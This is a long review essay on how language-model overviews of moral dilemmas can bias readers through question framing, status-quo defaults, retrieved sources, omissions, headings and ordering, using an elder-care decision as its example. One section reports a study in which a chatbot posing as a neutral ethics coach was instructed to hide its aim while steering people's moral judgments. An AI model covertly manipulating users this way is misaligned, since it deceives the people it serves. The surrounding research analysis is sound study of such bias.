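"Should my father move into residential care?" has none of the daughter's slant, but it is still a yes-or-no question about one of the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much that form affects models' answers. A model with a settled view that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?", but models often answer inconsistently. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, putting 20 established moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

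The method works on pairs of questions. Take the care-home case, and let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that a model favours the move when "yes" means the move ("Do you approve of moving him?"). Let *p*<sub>−</sub> be the probability that it favours the move when "no" means the move ("Do you oppose moving him?"). Huang then calculates

*z* = *p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub> − 1 and *b* = *p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>.

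The first figure, *z*, is the model's lean towards the move once the pull of the answer words has cancelled out, and *b* is that pull. Suppose *p*<sub>+</sub> is 0.3 and *p*<sub>−</sub> is 0.9. Then *z* is 0.2, a slight lean towards the move, and *b* is −0.6, a strong pull towards the word "no". Asking only the first question would make the model seem opposed to the move, and asking only the second would make it seem strongly in favour.

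A pull of this kind can have several causes. Huang printed "yes" and "no" in both orders to separate the pull of the word from the pull of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total pull of −0.91, where −1 is the maximum. Of this, −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever answer came last. Huang then replaced the words with neutral labels, A and B, and found a third cause, a preference for the affirmative verdict itself. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a total pull of only −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42. Asking this model the opposite question would not have revealed that preference.

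Huang describes how the pull depends on the model's own view with the formula

*p*<sub>±</sub> = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*).

Here θ is the model's lean, which Huang measured separately with graded ratings, *m* is the push from the form of the question, and *s* sets how gradually the model shifts from one answer to the other. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When θ is large compared with *m*, both forms of the question get the same answer. When θ is near zero, as it may be for a close question like the daughter's, the form can determine the answer.

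Overviews have the advantage here of being free text. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies committed to one course of action. Two other models, from different companies, read the replies and agreed on what the replies said in 99.3 per cent of cases. The decisions also matched the graded ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. An overview should therefore avoid the bias caused by the words "yes" and "no". But Huang's free-text prompts presented both courses of action, whereas the daughter's question names only the move. A preference for the affirmative could still favour whichever option a question names.

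*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a test of models on contested public issues, gives a hint of this. A model reworded each issue as a neutral choice between two positions, but the five models that answered the whole set still took the "pro" position more often than the "con" on 58 to 79 per cent of issues. This may partly reflect which positions the source had labelled "pro".

The form of the question also affects the layout of an overview. If the question is whether the father should move, the overview lists reasons for and against moving, and his house appears only in the objections. If the question is where he should live, the overview also lists reasons for the house, such as his forty years there, and reasons against it, such as the burning pan. The facts are the same, but in the first version only the care home gets its own list of reasons for and against. Huang did not test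 readers, so it is a guess that they would judge the two layouts differently.

A yes-or-no question also limits the options. Asking whether the father should live at home or in a care home leaves out the month's trial stay from the experts' list, as well as day care, which would give him company and supervision while his daughter works. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people and models are given options like these. They started with 307 two-option dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half about decisions an AI system might face. To each they added a compromise, which keeps an important aim from both sides through a concrete trade-off, and a reframed option, which changes the conflict by introducing a new principle, an overlooked person or a different time scale. In the care-home case,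 day care would be a compromise. A trial stay is closer to reframing, because it replaces a permanent decision with a temporary one.

Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time, so the original two options had often left out something people preferred. Choi and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments. In one, about wartime decisions, 71 per cent of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. In the other, people became much less willing to divert the runaway trolley when they could sacrifice themselves instead. The second result is more relevant to overviews because a new option changed what people thought of an old one. A daughter who reads about a trial stay may come to see a permanent move as hasty, even if she never arranges the trial.

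The fifteen models in the study chose the added options 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, but human participants chose the added options at nearly the same rate in both, so the dilemmas are less likely to explain the gap. Models may favour options written in the style of a model. If so, a chatbot that adds day care to the daughter's list might also describe it more favourably than the options she brought.

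Adding options also changed which values the models' choices expressed. In the dilemmas from film plots, the share of choices that expressed freedom fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points for seven leading models, but by only 0.8 points for people. Another model classified the choices, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The father's wish to stay at home is a claim to freedom, and a longer list of practical arrangements could draw attention away from it.

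In the film-plot dilemmas about safety and security, however, both people and models rarely chose the added compromises. The care-home question is partly about safety, and day care would not prevent another night like the one the father spent in the street. An overview that presented day care as the sensible middle course would be misleading unless it also mentioned that this option doesn't cover the nights.

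Models can produce such options when someone asks for them. In paired comparisons, evaluators preferred GPT-5's reframed options 67.7 per cent of the time and those written by graduate students or graduates 23.7 per cent. On feasibility, however, GPT-5 scored 43.8 per cent and the human writers 43.0, so its options were more attractive but hardly more workable. Because Choi and colleagues had instructed the models to write alternatives, their results do not show that a chatbot would mention day care to a daughter who asked only about a care home.

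### The existing state of affairs

The father lives at home, so "Should I move him?" makes staying there the default. If he had instead gone into the care home for six weeks after a hospital stay, his daughter would ask "Should I bring him home?", and staying in the care home would be the default. His dementia, his wishes and the fees would be the same in both cases.

Seth Wynes and colleagues tested this kind of reversal in their 2026 paper *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to Anthropocene Magazine, they sent 54,888 prompts about consumer choices and public policy to at least six models. In the policy prompts, lower emissions conflicted with another good, such as protecting a threatened species. The researchers varied which option was the existing policy, so some prompts were about adopting a measure and others about repealing it. On average,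 the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo than changing it, whether or not the existing policy was good for the climate.

Because the options changed places, their merits cannot explain the preference. But the ratio doesn't show how often the advice changed. Models could produce it by recommending the existing policy 75 per cent of the time and the new one 10 per cent of the time, or by mostly declining to choose and favouring the existing policy 15 to 2 when they did. Advice to governments about emissions is also very different from advice to a daughter about her father.

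A preference for the present arrangement can be reasonable. Moving takes money and effort, and once the family has sold the house the father cannot go back to it. An overview should mention these reasons so that the daughter can decide how much they matter. The influence becomes hidden when the overview lists the risks of moving and treats staying at home as free of risk. That would also be a factual mistake. The father's dementia may get worse and his daughter may not be able to keep up her evening visits, so the present arrangement may last only a few more months.

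One remedy is to describe both options as future arrangements, by asking whether he should spend the next year at home with his current help or in the care home. But this question leaves out the fact that he has lived in the house for forty years, so the overview has to include that among the considerations.

Wynes and colleagues also found that models were four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one before. The researchers don't know whether the models were following the users' habits or being sycophantic. If the daughter mentioned that her mother had spent her last years in a care home, a model might likewise treat residential care as normal for this family.

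### What retrieved sources bring in

Chatbots that search the web before replying bring other people's arguments into the overview. Triedman and Shmatikov tested how far such arguments sway a model. They took 107 contested issues, with human-written arguments on both sides, from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They gave each model either no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each, and asked which of two positions it took. They used six neutral wordings of each question, ran every combination 15 times and shuffled the arguments. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

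When Claude 3.5 Haiku saw no arguments, it split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. With only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2 per cent of the time. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health-care law, its view of the law was always negative. Adding one argument in favour reduced that to 6.7 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted the stance by more than half.

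Being open to arguments is a virtue in a moral adviser, and Triedman and Shmatikov do not judge how open a model should be. But a search engine may rank pages for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov also found that sources can make a model less reluctant to take sides. Claude Opus 4 refused to state a position on gun control 83.3 per cent of the time when it had no arguments to draw on, but the refusals disappeared when it was given arguments, even balanced ones. A chatbot that would give the daughter a neutral overview from its own training might therefore lean towards a verdict after a search.

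These are older models, and the prompts made them choose between two positions, so the results don't show how the models would divide a page of free text between the two sides. In an overview, though, retrieved arguments may reach the reader more directly, since the model can copy them into its list of considerations.

The neutral wording of the questions also kept out any slant that a real search would introduce. If the daughter's chatbot finds a page about how to tell when it is time for residential care, it picks up the assumption that the time will come. A page about keeping a parent at home carries the opposite assumption. Neither page is likely to discuss a month's trial. Search results also depend on who publishes, and a care home is more likely to have a website than the neighbour who found the father in the street. A chatbot could reduce the slant by first listing the options, including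 day care and the trial stay, and then searching for each by name.

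## Choosing which considerations, people and ethical frameworks to mention

After settling the question and its options, the writer of the care-home overview has to choose which considerations to include. The father's case easily yields thirty, and few readers want more than six or eight. Readers find it hard to notice what she leaves out. The daughter can object to a loaded phrase in the overview, but she can only object to the omission of a night carer if she thinks of one herself. Experiments suggest that people seldom think of missing considerations on their own.

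### Why readers do not correct for omissions

Omission neglect is the tendency to judge from the information given as though little were missing. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied a fault tree for a car that will not start. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. This one had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

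Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Students with the full tree had put about 39 of the 100 cases under these three branches and 8 under "all other problems", so students with the short tree should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better but still made only about half of the needed correction.

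The short tree had a branch for everything it left out, but that branch helped little. An overview that ends with "there may be other factors to consider" gives the daughter a similar catch-all.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out (availability). They may be unsure where a missing cause belongs, and count an ignition fault as a battery fault (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have left out only rare causes (credibility). Availability and ambiguity both contributed, but changing the credibility of the cover story made no difference. If the same holds for moral overviews, a daughter who distrusts chatbots is no better protected against omissions than one who trusts them, because distrust does not help her think of the night carer.

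Knowing the subject helps somewhat. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors with a shortened list of faults, though they still corrected too little. A social worker who has seen many families through this decision would probably notice that the night carer is missing, but the daughter, who will probably make the decision only once, may not.

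All these experiments measured estimates of how often things go wrong. The 100 cases must all be assigned to a category, so researchers can calculate what a full correction would be. A moral judgment has no fixed total, so nobody can say exactly how much weight the daughter ought to restore to what the overview left out. She also knows things about her own life that no overview contains. She may well remember a promise that the writer left out, but she is less likely to think of a form of care she has never heard of.

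Support theory covers the effect of detail as well as omission. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

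*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

To unpack a description is to name the possibilities it covers. If *A* covers *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, the theory holds that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*(*A*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose that, for the daughter, "something serious will go wrong at home this year" has a support of 4 and "nothing serious will go wrong" has 6. She judges the risk at 4/10, or 40 per cent. If the overview names a fall, a fire and another night in the street, with supports of 3, 2 and 2, her estimate rises to 7/13, or 54 per cent. If it instead breaks down the reassuring outcome, mentioning that his condition may stay stable or that extra help may arrive in time, with a support of 4 each, her estimate falls to 4/12, or 33 per cent.

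Tversky and Koehler confirmed in experiments that unpacking an event makes it seem more probable and that unpacking its alternative makes it seem less so. They also found that the judged probabilities of several separate possibilities tend to add up to more than 1, though by less when people judge frequencies. An overview might therefore do better to say how many of 100 such fathers have a serious fall. That would not remove the problem, since participants in the fault-tree study were also estimating cases out of 100.

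The formula is only approximate. It requires the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes to add up to exactly 1, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs that added up to more than 1 and others that added up to less, and extended the theory to allow for both.

### Two overviews of equal length

Suppose the daughter could rate, from 0 to 10, how much each consideration would matter to her after long reflection. Suppose also that she once promised her father he could stay in his house, and that her religion teaches children to look after their parents themselves. The weights below are invented.

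| For moving him | Weight | Against moving him | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| His safety | 9 | His wish to stay | 9 |
| Her own health | 8 | Her promise | 7 |
| Care at night | 7 | The familiar home | 6 |
| Time for her son | 4 | Her religious duty | 5 |
| Company for him | 3 | The cost | 4 |
| **Total** | **31** | **Total** | **31** |

If she weighed everything, she would find the two sides level. A writer with room for three considerations a side could give her either of these:

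> Residential care would keep him safe, protect your health and mean that someone is awake at night. On the other hand, he knows his home, children in your faith are expected to care for their parents, and the fees are high.

> Residential care would mean that someone is awake at night, leave you more time for your son and give him company. On the other hand, he wants to stay, you promised that he could, and he knows his home.

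The first overview has 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 for moving and 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 against, so it leans towards moving by 9. The second has 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 for moving and 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 against, so it leans towards staying by 8. These are the two extremes among the 100 ways to choose three considerations from each side. Of those 100, 11 are balanced and 21 lean by five points or more.

An attentive reader might notice that the first overview leaves out the father's wish and the second leaves out the danger he is in. A writer can include both and still slant the overview without leaving an obvious gap. One that sets his safety, her health and care at night (24) against his wish, her religious duty and the cost (18) leans towards moving by 6. One that sets his safety, time for her son and company (16) against his wish, her promise and the familiar home (22) leans towards staying by 6.

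Readers who restored some of the omitted considerations would feel less of the slant. The full lists are balanced, so the omitted considerations lean as far one way as the listed ones lean the other. If the listed considerations lean by *L* and a reader restores a fraction *r* of the omitted weight, the remaining lean is *L*(1 − *r*). The first overview's lean of 9 would fall to 4.5 at the mechanics' rate of about one half, but only to about 7.6 at the students' rate of about 0.16. These rates come from estimates about cars, so they give only a sense of scale.

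Adding up the weights works only if the considerations don't overlap, each weight stays the same whatever else is on the list, and no single consideration settles the matter. But most of the value of care at night is that it keeps the father safe, and the promise matters partly because he wished for it. If care at night counts only as part of his safety, the case for moving falls to 24. If he can still legally decide for himself, his wish may settle the matter, whatever the total on the other side. A daughter who believes that promises must always be kept could not use the table.

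### How headings add weight

Writers usually group considerations under headings, and the grouping can change how much weight readers give each one. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied a method in which an analyst divides the possible outcomes into events and people estimate the probability of each. The estimates drifted towards an even spread over the listed events, so they depended on how the analyst had divided the outcomes. This effect is called partition dependence.

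A simple formula can represent it. If a list has *n* categories and a person would otherwise give one of them a share *w*, her judged share is

λ × 1/*n* + (1 − λ) × *w*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the daughter would give her father's wishes half of the total weight, and λ is 0.4. In an overview headed "safety", "family" and "his wishes", his wishes receive a share of 0.43. If the writer divides "family" into her health, her marriage and her son, there are five headings and the share falls to 0.38. The text about his wishes is the same in both.

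In fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, people similarly judged a branch more important when it was shown as two. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. If this carries over to overviews, readers may give a consideration more weight when it is split across two headings than when it gets a longer paragraph under one.

Writers can split considerations without meaning to influence anyone. The father's safety can be divided into fire, falls, missed tablets and nights outside, each with its own remedy, while his wish to stay and the promise take one sentence each. Concrete harms are easier to divide than wishes and promises, so a writer with no opinion about the move may still end up with four headings for it and two against.

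Chatbots sometimes organise a moral overview by ethical framework, under the headings "utilitarian", "duty-based" and "virtue". Virtue ethics judges an act by the character it expresses, such as loyalty or courage. Sorting the daughter's considerations under these headings can test whether three equal sections cover as broad a range as they may seem to.

All five reasons for moving concern consequences, and so do two of the reasons against, the familiar home and the cost. The utilitarian section would therefore hold 41 of the 62 points and favour moving by 31 to 10. The father's wish, the promise and the religious duty belong in the duty-based section, which would hold the other 21 points, all for staying. Nothing on her list belongs in the virtue section, so the writer has to choose what to put there, and that choice may break the tie for a reader who treats the frameworks as three votes.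 A paragraph about loyalty and patience would favour staying, while one about compassion and honesty about one's limits would favour moving. Either would reword considerations from the other sections.

Choosing which ethical schools to use as headings is also a form of selection. These headings place the religious duty in the duty-based section, where a reader might mistake it for a remark about promises in general. Giving religion its own heading could give it too much weight. If every heading received an equal share, a consideration that accounts for 8 per cent of her total weight would receive a quarter.

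Fox and Clemen studied mutually exclusive events, but an act can be both kind and a breach of promise, so it is a guess that their findings apply to ethical frameworks. A cautious writer could still group considerations by the people they concern, which at least doesn't present the groups as competing judgments of the act.

### What models leave out

A writer's omissions may vary between overviews and could partly cancel out across many readers, but a model's omissions do not cancel out if it always leaves out the same thing. Wingate and colleagues call a model's regular failure to mention a relevant perspective omissive bias. (Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action.) If a chatbot never mentions religious duty, every daughter with these weights sees a case for staying that adds up to 26 instead of 31.

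Their AllFaith benchmark measures this for religion. Its 150 questions cover matters such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty without mentioning religion. The researchers put each question once to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the replies and gave credit for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. About 8 per cent of replies received credit. Most models scored close to 10 per cent, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more often.

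In the survey of Americans' expectations, 1,125 people each rated ten questions on whether they expected religion in the answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3 ("maybe"), and even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings.

The 8 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and models' replies differed most, so a typical moral question would probably show a smaller gap. Part of the gap may also be due to chance. Only 32 or 33 people rated most questions, and a question whose raters happened to expect a lot of religion was more likely to be kept. The starting pool was selective too, because the language model that picked many of the questions was told to keep only those where religion would be an important or natural part of a good answer.

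The result for all 343 questions is less exposed to this problem. Across them, models mentioned religion only slightly more often where people expected it more (correlation 0.257).

Other details of the study limit what it can establish. The survey asked about answers in a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a friend to suggest prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. The judge could also be strict about what counted as mentioning religion. GPT-5.4's reply to a user who regretted a year of mistakes suggested a "spiritual advisor" among other people to talk to, yet Wingate and colleagues present it as a reply without religion. They also claim that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions than in practical ones, but their results section lists grief and happiness among the themes with more mentions, while their discussion lists them among those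 with the fewest. The consortium behind the benchmark consists largely of religious universities, which may explain why it looked for this omission before others did.

The evidence on values in general comes from Russo and colleagues' comparison of models with Reddit commenters, in which the models' ten most common values made up most of their reasons. The researchers extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from the texts and grouped them into 60 values. They measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 when every reason appeals to the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. The commenters averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46. The gap was widest on dilemmas that divided the commenters, where an overview is most likely to be needed.

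Commenters raised some values noticeably more often than models did, including convenience, self-care, protection and child welfare. In the care-home case, self-care and child welfare correspond to the daughter's own health and the time she has for her son, which together make up 12 of the 31 points for moving. Autonomy, the value models raised most often, supports the father's wish to stay. A chatbot with the same pattern might therefore favour staying, although care and well-being, the next most common values, could lead it to mention the daughter's health.

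The study compared single models with a crowd. One model supplied many reasons for the same dilemma, while each human reason could come from a different person. This is the right comparison for judging a model's influence, because one model brings the same favourite values to millions of people. One could object that any single commenter would have favourite values too, but a commenter advises only a few strangers. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, are now old.

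### What models list when someone asks for a list

Zhu and Lazar (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Researchers had previously scored models' free-text analyses against these checklists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. For a sample of 100 dilemmas, another model judged how many of the philosophers' points the models' checklists contained.

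| Model | Score for a free-text analysis | Points covered in a checklist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% | 11.7 |

The small LLaMA model did about as well as the leading models at making a checklist but much worse at writing an analysis. This suggests that many omissions happen when a model selects what to include from the relevant considerations it already has available. Zhu and Lazar do not think this counts against the models, since good reasoning organises the relevant considerations and need not list them all. But readers of a moral overview do not see the considerations left out at this stage.

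Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The judge looked only for the same underlying point in a checklist, but scored the free-text analyses against the philosophers' exact criteria, some of which were demanding. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewriting changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models' free-text analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. So models leave out fewer considerations than the original scores implied. But general criteria are easier to satisfy with vague writing. An overview that mentions "safety concerns" meets a general criterion about safety, but its readers may never think of the burning pan.

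The models' checklists also contained considerations that the philosophers had not listed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They chose these dilemmas because the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points in them, so the choice did not favour the models. However, GPT-5.4, one of the models compared, also helped to decide which points were unique, and its ratio of 4.44 to 1 was the highest of the eleven.

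Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion, separate facts from assumptions, or propose practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a role, the totals are close, with 1,448 unique points from the models and 1,330 from the philosophers. The philosophers more often raised general duties and effects on careers and institutions, while the models more often raised dignity, shame and deception. The care-home overview, for example, could easily have missed the father's dignity.

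A philosopher's checklist also can't show that a model has left out a consideration if philosophers tend to overlook it too. A model could score 89 per cent on the checklist and still mention religion in only one in ten of its replies to the AllFaith questions.

### A neutral persona that selects one side

A chatbot can also select considerations to persuade. Teng and colleagues did this with the chatbot that shifted the moral ratings of young adults in Hong Kong. They gave it the persona of an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was guiding the person.

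The chatbot's main technique was to choose which considerations to emphasise. If a participant had rated an act as only slightly immoral, it was supposed to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties that come with a role, the number of people affected and the alternatives the person had ignored. If the participant had judged the act harshly, it was supposed to bring up motives, pressure, missing information and ways of putting things right. Any of these considerations could belong in an honest overview. The chatbot began by restating the event without value judgments, then raised the considerations calmly through questions and comparisons.

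Each conversation lasted five minutes. Of the 47 participants who returned two weeks later, 26 had ratings that the chatbot had pushed in both directions. Among these 26, low ratings had risen by an average of 1.25 points at first and 1.48 at the follow-up, while high ratings had fallen by 0.39 at first and 0.53 at the follow-up. Across all 47, high ratings had fallen by 0.50 at first and 0.67 at the follow-up. The chatbot hardly changed how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, so a reader's moral judgment can apparently shift without an equal change in what she wants done.

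The chatbot probably did not cause all of the shift's growth over the two weeks. Participants also rated acts they had not discussed, and those ratings barely changed during the session. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings among them had also fallen, which Teng and colleagues attribute to the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle. The immediate shift is therefore better established than its later growth.

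The experiment does not isolate the effect of selection, because the control conversations were about topics such as cats and dogs. Five minutes of questions about an act might change someone's view of it, whatever the questions are. The chatbot also pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their first rating was exactly 5, and they might have moved there anyway after thinking longer about the other side. A better test would add a group that talked to the same chatbot while it drew on both lists of considerations. The study shows that a chatbot with a neutral manner can still shift moral judgments, but not how much of the shift came from the choice of considerations.

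### A procedure for choosing

A writer can limit these problems without knowing whether the father should move. She should begin by listing the stakeholders, because naming each person leads her to ask how every option would affect them. A list of arguments tends to cover only the people in the user's message, here the father and the daughter, while a list of stakeholders also includes the daughter's husband and son, her brother, the paid carer and the neighbour. The neighbour is useful to include even though he has little at stake, because thinking about who watches the street at night leads the writer to the night carer. For each option, including the trial stay and day care, the writer then notes what each person would gain or lose.

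The next step is to gather considerations from sources that are unlikely to share the same gaps. A second chatbot is a poor choice if it is the only other source. Wingate and colleagues tested 27 models from many companies, and the answers from nearly all of them contained little about religion. A professional checklist, accounts by families who have faced the decision, and someone from the daughter's religious community would probably add more. The daughter probably would too, because only she knows about the promise.

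A chatbot has only seconds to choose what to mention, so it cannot consult outside people such as a priest. It can ask the user one or two questions before it replies. It can also write out a full list of considerations before composing the overview, since models include more considerations in a list than in prose. Russo and colleagues worked out which values people tend to invoke on each topic, drew a random sample of those values and told the model to reason from them. By their measures, this improved the models' alignment with people by 64.3 per cent and the variety of values by 13.1 per cent.

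The writer should then combine considerations that are really the same, so that fire, falls and nights outside are not listed as three reasons against the father's one wish.

Finally, she has to cut the list, and she should do so by a rule she can state. With the weights in the table, keeping the three heaviest considerations on each side leaves 24 for moving and 22 against, a lean of 2 towards moving. Dropping everything below 5 leaves three considerations for moving, totalling 24, and four against, totalling 27, a lean of 3 towards staying. Neither rule is neutral, but both produce a much smaller lean than the worst selections, and anyone can check whether the writer followed them.

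In practice nobody has the weights, so the writer needs a rule that works without them. She might include a consideration if at least two of her sources raised it, which favours common concerns and would probably drop the promise. Or she might include it if it could change what a stakeholder would choose, which would keep the promise in the overview but let in more material. She should choose the rule before she sees what it removes. Otherwise she can try several and pick the one that drops whatever she would rather not discuss.

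## Ordering the considerations

After cutting her list, the writer has to decide what order to put it in. The same six considerations can appear in 720 different orders. If the daughter's judgment depends on which order she gets, that is an order effect. Two such effects are primacy, which favours the first item, and recency, which favours the last.

Suppose the care-home overview opens with the burning pan and closes with the father's wish to stay. The daughter leans towards the move if the first consideration influences her more (a primacy effect), and towards leaving him where he is if the last one does (a recency effect). Psychologists have found both effects, and sometimes neither.

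### Moral cases in sequence

In the best-known experiments on order in moral judgment, people judged several dilemmas one after another. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants three series of dilemmas, each in one order or its reverse. Order affected the answers in a series built on a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in the other two.

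Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed those figures and noticed a difference in one of the series that had seemed unaffected. On a scale from −5 to 5, participants gave the switch version of the trolley problem an average rating of 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two dilemmas about killing a healthy person to save five patients. Ratings of the two medical dilemmas barely changed. Because this comparison singles out one dilemma from already published results, it is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

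Wiegmann and colleagues then tested the hypothesis on 50 people in Göttingen. A runaway train is about to kill three workers, and a railway employee can save them in one of five ways, each of which kills one bystander. The most acceptable is to press a switch, and the least acceptable is to push someone off a bridge. Half the participants judged the five cases in order from the push to the switch, and half in reverse order. A separate group of 100 students judged only one case each. Everyone rated whether the employee should act on a scale from 1 to 6.

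| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with the switch | Sequence starting with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

Most people who began with the switch approved of pressing it, but 68 per cent of those who began with the push opposed pressing the switch when they reached it. The push received the same rating whether it came before or after the switch. Refusals carried over much more than approvals did. Of the 20 people who began by opposing the push, 17 still opposed the switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 opposed the push when they reached it.

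Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations that their experiment could not distinguish. People may feel they need to justify forbidding an act but not permitting it, so someone who refuses to push a man may settle on a principle such as "never kill an innocent person" and apply it to the next case. Or the push may provoke a strong emotion that affects later judgments and is itself hard to influence. The samples were small, and seeing five nearly identical cases in a row probably encouraged people to carry their answers over from one to the next.

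Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in trained philosophers and two comparison groups. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the same study, reports that order also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of achieving it, which would explain why pressing the switch is better than pushing the man. Of the philosophers who had judged the switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had judged the push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to favour the same conclusion, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent.

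That would be alarming, because it suggests that the order of examples can change the principles of people who teach ethics. But the result did not hold up in a later test. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who held graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. This time 59 per cent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, and few participants matched the earlier conditions exactly, so it doesn't refute the first result outright.

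The effect on judgments of the cases themselves did hold up. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated the switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a *d* of 0.62. Ratings of the push also changed slightly, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, so Wiegmann and colleagues' claim that order doesn't affect judgments of strongly condemned acts is only approximately true. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, and the study was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups. Ethics specialists seemed to shift more than their colleagues, though chance could explain that.

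The researchers also asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long but showed the same order effects. A moral overview encourages roughly this kind of reflection, so writers shouldn't assume that thoughtful readers will correct for order.

But these experiments varied the order of whole cases, and participants judged each case before they saw the next. The reader of a moral overview usually judges one case, once, after reading several considerations. Wiegmann and colleagues distinguish the two situations and studied only the sequence of cases. People's sense of which features of a case matter may also be steadier than their verdicts. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, describes a study in which framing did not affect that sense.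 But a reader can agree that a promise is relevant wherever it appears and still give it more weight in one position than in another.

The findings on cases apply more directly to overviews that discuss several options or use analogies. If the daughter first reads about a permanent move and strongly dislikes it, she may be more inclined to reject the month's trial stay in the next paragraph. An opening comparison with someone forced out of his own house could have a similar effect. Nobody has tested either effect.

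### Who gets the last word

Courts have to set an order for arguments, and they differ on which side speaks last. According to Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, British rules let the defence address the court last, whereas in American federal trials the prosecution argues first and also gives a final rebuttal after the defence responds. Experiments with mock jurors also conflict. Some found more guilty verdicts when incriminating evidence came first, and others when it came last.

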